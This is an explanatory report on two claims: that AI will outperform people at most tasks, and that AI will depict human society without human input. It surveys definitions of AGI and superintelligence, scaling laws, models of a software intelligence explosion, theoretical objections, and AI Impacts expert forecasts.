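# Whether AI will outperform people at most tasks and depict the human world without human input

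## What the two claims mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do tasks people do by thinking, such as translating a letter, reading an X-ray or writing a program. Since the field began, people have disagreed about how much such systems can do. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing hoped that machines would one day "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields" (quoted in *Superintelligence and Law*, 2026).

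This report considers two separate claims about AI. The first is that AI will do most or all tasks better than people. The second is that AI will produce its own accounts of human life and society, as texts, images, databases or simulated populations, without people supplying the material or making the choices. A person can hold either claim and reject the other. Both depend heavily on wording. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND trace much of the apparent disagreement over when artificial general intelligence will arrive to differing definitions. But they add that people who share a definition and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

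### The first claim

The strictest wording in common use comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The survey asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge feasibility, not adoption. Under this definition, HLMI has not arrived if machines still do even one of the remaining tasks worse than people. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same name for a much weaker standard. As Sarma and colleagues report it, machines had only to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

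Changing "every" to "most" also raises the question of who picks the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a result on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever makes the claim usually chooses the set. The result itself may still be sound.

HLMI includes physical work, and the same survey covered folding laundry, wiring a house and surgery. Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental work, leave out manual labour, so a system could meet them without being able to mend a roof.

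Definitions vary just as much in which people they compare AI with. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels, on which a "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th, a "virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "superhuman" one above everybody. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard and scores systems over ten areas of mental ability. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, scored 57%, with long-term memory a conspicuous weakness. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a much stricter definition, by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, which requires an AGI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

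HLMI depends on cost as well as quality, so a machine that does a day's legal work flawlessly for ten times a lawyer's fee does not count towards it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a standing panel of experts and practised forecasters, allows an AGI to cost up to five times the equivalent human labour. But the quality of its work must exceed that of the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote in the same publication gives a different target, which is to beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

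Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in almost every field. The idea goes back to the "ultraintelligent machine" that I. J. Good described in 1965. Bostrom took it up in 2014, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that his version covers social skills and general wisdom as well as science. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, goes further and compares superintelligence with whole organisations of experts.

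| Term | Source | Tasks | Physical work | Human standard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Grace and colleagues | Every task | Included | Better than human workers | Cheaper than people |
| Full automation of labour | Grace and colleagues | Every occupation | Included | Better than human workers | Cheaper than people |
| AGI | Sarma and colleagues | Most economically valuable work | Left open | At or above human level | No condition |
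| AGI | *A Definition of AGI* | Ten cognitive areas | Left out | Equal to a well-educated adult | No condition |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Left out | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Up to five times human labour |
| AGI | Genewein and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks | Left out | Equal to the median person | No condition |
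| Superintelligence | Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all | Not spelled out | Better than large groups of experts | No condition |

Full automation of labour looks like HLMI under another name. It is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and since occupations consist of tasks, a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. Yet the researchers in the 2023 survey gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation only by 2116, and a later round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), still left the two 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents may have reacted to the framing alone. There were other differences too: only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question on full automation followed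 a run of questions about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon. Actual use does not explain the gap, because both questions concerned feasibility. (Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring deployment, which the survey's wording does not support.)

Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence is the hardest of these to meet. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the year because better tools make people more capable, which would otherwise keep raising the standard. HLMI and full automation come next, because their definitions contain the word "every" and include physical work. The ranking is not strict, because a superintelligence that cost more to run than the wages it saved would fail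 the test for HLMI.

Some researchers think the first claim is already true under a loose enough definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online poll from October 2026 in which 22.3% of 103 researchers said that AGI exists, where AGI meant doing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Only 5.9% said that superintelligence exists. A poll this small is weak evidence about the field, but it shows that saying "we have AGI" conveys little by itself.

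### Language models and agents

Most of the current argument is about large language models. These are programs that developers train to predict text, mostly text written by people, and then adjust to answer questions and carry out tasks.

Training begins with an enormous collection of web pages, books, articles and program code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For example, a passage might begin "The mill closed in" and continue "1974". If the model gave "1974" a probability *p*, its error is −ln *p*, which is about 3.0 when *p* is 0.05 and about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5. An algorithm then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over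 trillions of tokens. Nobody enters facts by hand; the model learns spelling, grammar, facts and ways of arguing because they all help it predict the next token. It learns the writers' errors and prejudices the same way.

A model at this stage only continues text, so it may respond to a question with a list of further questions. Developers therefore train it on example answers written by people, and then on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. They often train a second model to imitate those judgements and do most of the scoring. They also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics or coding problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. People don't have to rate each attempt, but they usually choose the problems and write the checks. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if good training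 data runs short, models may keep learning from data they generate by acting in simulations and in the real world.

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools towards a goal. The model writes a request, say for a web search or a calculation. Ordinary software executes it and adds the result to the text the model receives, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit. The term has no standard definition, as *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) shows by comparing companies. OpenAI's definition emphasizes getting tasks done independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasizes a model that directs its own process and use of tools. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, pursuit of goals, and consistency over time. Agents make a considerable practical difference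 to the second claim, because a plain chatbot works from its training and what a user types, whereas an agent can fetch a town's census tables itself.

### The second claim

A depiction is any output that presents people or society as being a certain way, such as a newspaper profile, a photograph, a table of household incomes or a simulated electorate. A depiction can be false, so predicting that machines will depict the human world is different from predicting that they will depict it accurately.

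Depictions also differ from a system's internal representations, which are the states inside it that stand for things outside. Lassiter and Bent describe an old division in agent design between systems that reason over a symbolic representation of their surroundings and systems that have none and follow rules of the form "if this, do that". A warehouse robot with a floor plan in its memory is of the first kind, but it depicts nothing until somebody prints the plan. A ten-line script that puts census figures into a template, on the other hand, produces a depiction of a town while representing almost nothing. The second claim is about outputs, which people can read and compare with the facts.

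"Without human input" is the slippery part, because it can refer to five separate things:

1. Human-made training data: the texts, pictures and code by people from which the model learned.
2. Recorded observation of people: censuses, surveys, payment records, traffic counts, satellite images. The people in these records need not have written anything.
3. The prompt or goal: somebody's decision that this depiction should exist, and what it should cover.
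4. Feedback and selection: ratings of the model's answers during training, or a person picking the best of several drafts.
5. Editing before release: corrections, cuts and fact-checking.

The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues is a useful example because they disclose how they made it. Language models wrote most of the prose. The lead researcher supplied outlines and direction, and the team went through dozens of rounds of comment and revision. They also checked every citation, since the models had sometimes cited papers that did not exist. It is roughly true that a machine wrote this report, but false that it was produced without human input, because people supplied the prompts, feedback and editing, even leaving aside what the models had learned from.

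In a hypothetical case with far less supervision, a company runs an agent that writes a 1,000-word portrait of every town in the country once a year and posts each one to a website automatically. One of these is a river town of 9,000 people with a closed paper mill. Nobody at the company has heard of the town. The portrait includes its population, a description of the commuters who leave for the city at seven, and a remark that the mill's closure "still shapes local life".

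No one edited the portrait before release, so the company can truthfully advertise that no human wrote or corrected a word. People did shape the prompt indirectly, because someone decided that towns should have portraits and that a portrait should mention work and history, though no one asked for a portrait of this town. Human feedback was also indirect. Raters had earlier rewarded the model for a certain kind of answer, and the portrait's warm, even tone may well come from them, though nobody chose between drafts of this text.

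The text relies on recorded observation throughout. The population figure comes from a census that residents filled in, and the number of commuters comes from traffic counts. The text also relies on human-made training data, which is harder to see. The remark about the mill has no source in any table. The model was trained on thousands of accounts of other mill towns that contain similar remarks, so this one may be true of the town, or it may only repeat what people usually write about such places.

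So the depiction is free of human input in the sense that no person edits it, but it relies heavily on material from people. Removing one kind of input does not remove the others. A company that stopped using human raters would still have census data and human writing, and a model that had never seen human writing could still receive traffic counts. Deciding whether a machine could describe actual people with no data about them would take argument as well as experiment.

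The five kinds also show why the second claim does not follow from the first. The word "unaided" in the definition of HLMI rules out a human helper while the machine does the task, but not training on human writing or looking things up in human records. An HLMI might write a better portrait of the town than any journalist and still depend on the census as much as the journalist does. Conversely, a system far short of HLMI could produce the unedited portrait on the website.

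### What would count as evidence

Outperforming people on one test only partly supports the first claim. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models now exceed PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but those questions all have known answers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to gather broader evidence. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give a system several tasks for each faculty, keep the tasks private so that the answers cannot leak into training data, and have an independent party audit them. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education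 would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The results would show where the system falls within the human range on each faculty, including any weakness in memory in a system that reasons well.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that there are few suitable tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that cognitive tests do not replace trials in the setting where a system will be used. Scoring in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would not be enough to qualify a system as HLMI. That would also require comparisons with specialists in their own jobs, results on physical work, and cost figures. Expert surveys and trend lines are evidence about when such results might come.

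Evidence for the second claim has to show both which human inputs were absent and how well the depiction matches facts that the system could not have copied. The obvious test is to withhold one input, hold the others steady and measure what gets worse. For the river town, a researcher could cut off the agent's access to the census and traffic counts, ask it what share of residents commute, and compare its answer with a count taken after the model's training ended. Fluent prose about the mill would not support the claim, because a model can produce it for a town that does not exist.

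## Theoretical arguments that machines will or will not surpass people

Some people argue from general facts about brains, computation or research, rather than from test scores or surveys, that machines must overtake people or that they cannot.

### Brains and scaling laws

The oldest argument in favour is that human brains are physical objects with general intelligence. If one arrangement of matter can think, it is physically possible for people to build another that can. So a machine as capable as a person is possible.

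Few researchers dispute that brains are physical, which suggests that a machine could in principle do what they do. Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that mathematical understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can reproduce, but he allowed that another kind of machine might use those processes. Still, people might never find the design for such a machine, or it might cost too much to count as HLMI.

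The existence of human-level intelligence does not prove that anything better is possible, because people could already be near a ceiling. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that humans are presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. People also differ widely in ability, and humanity still gains from a larger population and more specialisation, which would be odd if it had reached a limit. Intelligence in general plausibly has room to improve, though some individual tasks do have a ceiling.

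Scaling laws offer a more specific reason to expect progress, because they concern methods that companies already use. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's error falls as a power of the computing power (compute) spent on training it:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α, with α ≈ 0.05

Here L is the average of −ln *p*, the error on each token, C is compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. Halving the error takes 2^20 times the compute, which is about a million. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by separating the number of parameters, N, from the number of training tokens, D:

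L(N, D) = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it an error of about 1.94 (1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, with each term rounded). The 1.69 is E, the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

These formulas imply that machines will surpass people only if lower error brings greater ability and companies can keep scaling for long enough. Error is only loosely linked to ability, and neither formula gives the error at which a model would outperform human lawyers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index has risen in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of compute, by about 6.5 points per unit of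 natural logarithm, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. But no point on this scale marks human-level performance on every task. Unless algorithms improve, each further 15 points also takes ten times as much compute as the last.

A model trained on human text need not be limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it, although this is a common objection. One model learns from specialists in thousands of fields, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards a correct proof whether or not any person has written it before. Scaling laws are good evidence that more compute will keep improving models, but much weaker evidence about what the improved models will be able to do.

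### Good's argument

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion."

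This does not require a program to rewrite itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good as describing feedback in technological development, in which AI agents, people and automated tests may all take part. Its defining feature is that improvements in one cycle increase the capacity for improvement in the next. AI doing a growing share of research does not by itself show that this feedback is occurring.

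"Unquestionably" is too strong, because better designers may face harder problems. Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show how progress could either slow down or speed up. One AI system runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second and third doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If the times kept shrinking at this rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

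The general version needs a single number, r, which is how many times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. To double efficiency once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. So each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 this ratio is exactly 1 and growth is exponential. At r = 1.4 it is 0.82. If the first doubling took 30 days, the next would take 25 and then 20, and the whole infinite series would end after about 167 days. At r = 0.7 the ratio is 1.35, and the doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. That is a fizzle, but software would still become about thirty times more efficient in the first ten months.

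Software can improve only so much on fixed hardware, and r has to fall towards zero as software approaches that limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think the limit lies just above the first AI systems able to do all AI research, but nobody has measured how far above them it is.

Researchers can already estimate r from human research. Eth and Davidson collect the estimates below, which the research group Epoch AI made. The last column shows the formula's result for each estimate.

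| Field | Central estimate of r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability, a type of logic puzzle | 3.5 | 0.61 |

Most of these are above 1, but only computer vision closely resembles current AI development, and its range extends below 1, where progress would slow. The estimates also measure research effort by the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson raise the figure to somewhere between 1 and 4 to allow for gains that efficiency measures miss, such as new abilities and better techniques applied after training. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more compute to work with, and AI researchers on fixed hardware would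 not. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes 0.71 times as long, so their best guess leaves open whether there would be an explosion.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that such estimates rest on weak data and misspecified models, and that targeted experiments would do more to settle the matter. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a more elaborate model by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, complained that its formal presentation hid how many of its inputs were guesses. The formula for r is arithmetically sound, but its inputs are poorly known.

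Critics often point out that research gets harder over time. Economists have documented this in many industries, where companies need ever more researchers to keep up the same rate of improvement. François Chollet, an AI researcher, has used diminishing returns to argue against an intelligence explosion. But the model already includes diminishing returns. At r = 1.4, each doubling needs 64% more research than the last and still arrives sooner. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point about research in general, arguing that progress can speed up even as each advance takes more effort, if more work happens in parallel and people can reuse more of each other's findings.

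### Bottlenecks and the present strength of the feedback

AI research requires chips to run experiments as well as thinking, but the growth model includes only the thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other training that fed into no released model.

Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists often describe this with a function such as

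Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is research output, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour. Take ρ = −1 and start with K = L = 1, so that Y is also 1. However many AI researchers a company adds, Y never reaches 2, because all of them are waiting for the same chips. If ρ is between 0 and 1, labour can substitute for compute and output has no such ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements in AI research. Their baseline model implied that the two are substitutes. A second model, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, implied that they are complements, in which case compute would be a bottleneck. Ten years of data from four companies are not enough to choose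 between the models.

Eth and Davidson list ways around a shortage of chips. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. Training runs that last months would also slow the cycle of improvement, but developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. They think long training runs would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

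A harder problem is that some algorithms may help only at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until training compute increases. Progress could also come in spurts, because if AI improves one stage of training but not another, the unimproved stage comes to account for nearly all of the cost. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares current agents to robots that help in an orchard but pick only the low-hanging fruit, since many observers report that agents contribute to research but make only the easier advances.

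*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats human labour as the constraint. In its model, better technology lets each unit of compute do more research and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so the ones left to people limit overall progress. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can show when AI could replace human researchers' thinking but not whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

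Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is at present. For capabilities to keep accelerating with no extra people or chips, the product of three numbers has to exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which corresponds to r. They put it at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year. The second is the response of capability to better algorithms, which is the 6.5 from the Epoch index. The third, x, is how much each extra point on that index increases research productivity. Since 1 × 6.5 × x must exceed 1, x must exceed about 0.15, which means each point has to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

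Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released with the company's coding agent in February 2025. Early studies found no clear gain from AI in engineering work, but Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with its models. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Self-sustaining acceleration would have required more than a ninefold gain, so Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be strengthening.

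This is probably right about the period as a whole, since they consider even the fourfold figure too high. But an average may not show a recent jump. If the entire gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, above the threshold. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), which tests AI systems, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

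AI researchers are divided too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it would happen, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The 25 came from 182 people invited, and some were found through personal contacts, so the balance of views may differ across the field.

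Even a successful feedback loop might not produce machines that are better than people at everything, because success at some tasks, such as running a school, is harder to check automatically than success at others, such as finding a faster algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow, easily checked skills than in all skills at once. Good avoided this difficulty by assuming a machine that already surpassed people at every intellectual activity, so he explained how machines might far surpass people but not how they would first match them.

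### The intractability proof

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that nobody can build human-like AI by training it on data in any feasible amount of time. Their claim is stronger than that of most sceptics, who doubt the pace of progress or a particular method.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer working under ideal conditions, who can use any learning method and has error-free examples that pair a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer must find a program of limited length that responds to new situations in a human-like way noticeably more often than random guessing would. The researchers show that a fast method for finding such a program would also give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.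 Computer scientists generally believe that no such method exists. If they are right, the researchers argue, the engineer cannot succeed either, because the work required grows faster than any polynomial as situations become more complex.

Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), argues that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviours are related. The proof shows at most that no method can learn every possible pattern of behaviour, including patterns constructed to be difficult. Human behaviour is only one pattern, and it may have regularities that make it easier to learn. Repairing the proof would require a precise definition of "human-like" and an account of which patterns a given learning system learns most easily.

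Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. School timetabling is also intractable in the general case, but schools produce timetables every year because they don't face the worst cases. A result about how difficulty grows with problem size also doesn't establish the size at which it becomes prohibitive. Nor does a machine have to behave like a person to outperform one. Chess programs beat every human player without playing like humans. A repaired proof would rule out only one route to HLMI, imitating people from examples. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human-like machines may be possible in principle.

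### Objections that imply delay

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning only very recently, so the older skills are harder for engineers to reproduce even though they feel effortless.

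Some recent evidence fits Moravec's paradox. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading systems do well on expert-level questions but struggle to count the objects in an image or to reason about physical space. But the paradox is a loose generalisation. Recognising faces is also an evolutionarily old skill, and machines became good at it once developers had enough pictures. At most, Moravec's reasoning predicts the order in which machines will master tasks. If he is right, HLMI and full automation of labour would be delayed more than AGI under most definitions. The argument from the brain also applies to how the brain controls the hands.

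Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, objects to how AI systems are trained. His main example, in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), is that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the best driving systems of the time needed millions or billions of labelled examples and still drove less reliably. LeCun's explanation is that the teenager already has a world model, an internal model of how things behave. For example, a new driver knows that snow is slippery without ever having driven on it.

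LeCun proposed a system that learns such a model largely from video. One part would convert what it sees into an abstract summary, and another would predict the next summary rather than every detail of the next frame, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. The system would choose actions by predicting their results. LeCun has since argued that language models alone will never reach human-level intelligence. One reason he has given in talks is that if every token has a chance *e* of taking an answer irretrievably off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. For *e* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, that is 37%.

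The calculation assumes that models cannot recover from errors, but a model can go back if it notices a mistake, as can an agent that runs its code and reads the error message. LeCun has identified a real problem, since Bengio and colleagues list recovery from basic errors in long tasks among the weaknesses of current systems. However, the length of task that models can complete has grown quickly, which should not have happened if errors simply accumulated. His example of the teenager supports the claim that people learn from less data more strongly than the claim that language models cannot reach the same level with more. LeCun also wants to build human-level AI, but by another route. If he is right, the outcome comes later, after researchers have made his approach or some other one work.

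Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world at about the speed of earlier general-purpose technologies. A new method has to become a product, and organisations then have to change how they work to use it. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

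Most of these arguments concern adoption rather than feasibility, so high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) could arrive while hospitals still employed doctors. Slow adoption would also delay feasibility somewhat, because developers learn from real use. For example, companies could collect driving data only as fast as they could safely put self-driving cars on the road.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that few real tasks resemble chess, where human limitations leave machines a lot of room to do better. In forecasting an election, for example, chance limits everybody's accuracy, and they doubt that AI can do much better than trained people using simple software. If they are right about even a few tasks, machines will never be much better than people at everything. Machines could still be slightly better and far cheaper, which is all that the definition of HLMI requires.

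## What surveyed experts and named forecasters expect

Nobody can work out from theory alone when HLMI will arrive, so several organisations have asked people who know the field to guess. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of these surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts invites every author it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 people with papers at two machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and 352 of them answered, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2023 it added four more venues, which brought the number of invitations to about 20,000.

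Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey had a narrower sample. Only 29 of its 170 respondents were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI, and AGI specialists were the group most likely to reply. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that such specialists might be predisposed to expect human-level machines early.

The latest round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published in 2023 and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts lists no later round, so the newest answers in the series predate every model released in 2025 and 2026.

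| Round | Respondents | Share who replied | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The HLMI date for the 2022 survey comes from Grace and colleagues; a preliminary summary, *2022 ai expert survey results* (2022), gives 2059. Either way, the date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved about 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the 2024 round. In the 2023 round, researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

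Each round surveys a partly new set of authors, so these shifts do not show that individual researchers changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey of 296 people, including some who had answered the AI Impacts survey in 2016. The returning group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

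### How the answers become one date

Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them receive fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half receive fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give a probability for each. AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, which starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. The group's forecast for any time *t* is the average of the individual curves:

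F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Suppose three respondents put even odds at 10, 20 and 200 years, and each one's answers fit the simplest curve in the gamma family. Their combined curve reaches 50% after about 25 years, whereas the average of their three dates is 77 years and the median is 20. The very late answer still affects the headline date, but much less than it affects the average.

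The fitted gamma curve also adds information that respondents did not give. It always approaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent someone who thinks HLMI may never come. It also supplies a date for even odds when a respondent has given only, say, a 30% chance within 50 years. This matters most for full automation of labour, for which the even-odds date in the 2023 survey was 93 years away. Tom Adamczewski has since reanalysed the 2023 answers in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and his code is open, so anyone can try other ways of combining them.

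Forecasts are much later when respondents are given fixed years instead of fixed probabilities. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities forecast even odds of HLMI within 17 years, while those given fixed years forecast even odds within 34. AI Impacts had assigned the two versions at random, so the wording alone moved the date from about 2040 to about 2057. This difference is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The change between rounds still seems to be real, because Grace and colleagues also found it when they compared only people given fixed probabilities, and because even 34 years is less than the 37 years that the 2022 respondents gave overall.

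They also made an indirect estimate by asking researchers what fraction of the progress needed for human-level performance in their own area had occurred since they started working in it, then extrapolating from that rate. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly. But this method assumes a steady rate, and most respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers.

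Respondents disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. In 2016, those from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74. The larger sample in 2023 estimates the average researcher's view more precisely, but Grace and colleagues note that individual forecasts had not converged.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

The survey answers put full automation of labour later than HLMI, both at even odds and at a 10% chance. In the 2023 answers, the chance of HLMI reached 10% in 2027, and that of full automation only in 2037. Yet jobs consist of tasks, so full automation should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date.

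AI Impacts assigned the two questions to different respondents at random. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about labour. The gap between the two dates therefore has to come from the questions or from what preceded them, not from differences between the two groups.

The HLMI question's assumption that science continues undisrupted could explain the whole 56-year gap only if researchers expected wars, bans or other disruptions serious enough to hold AI back for decades. The assumption seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it may explain some of it.

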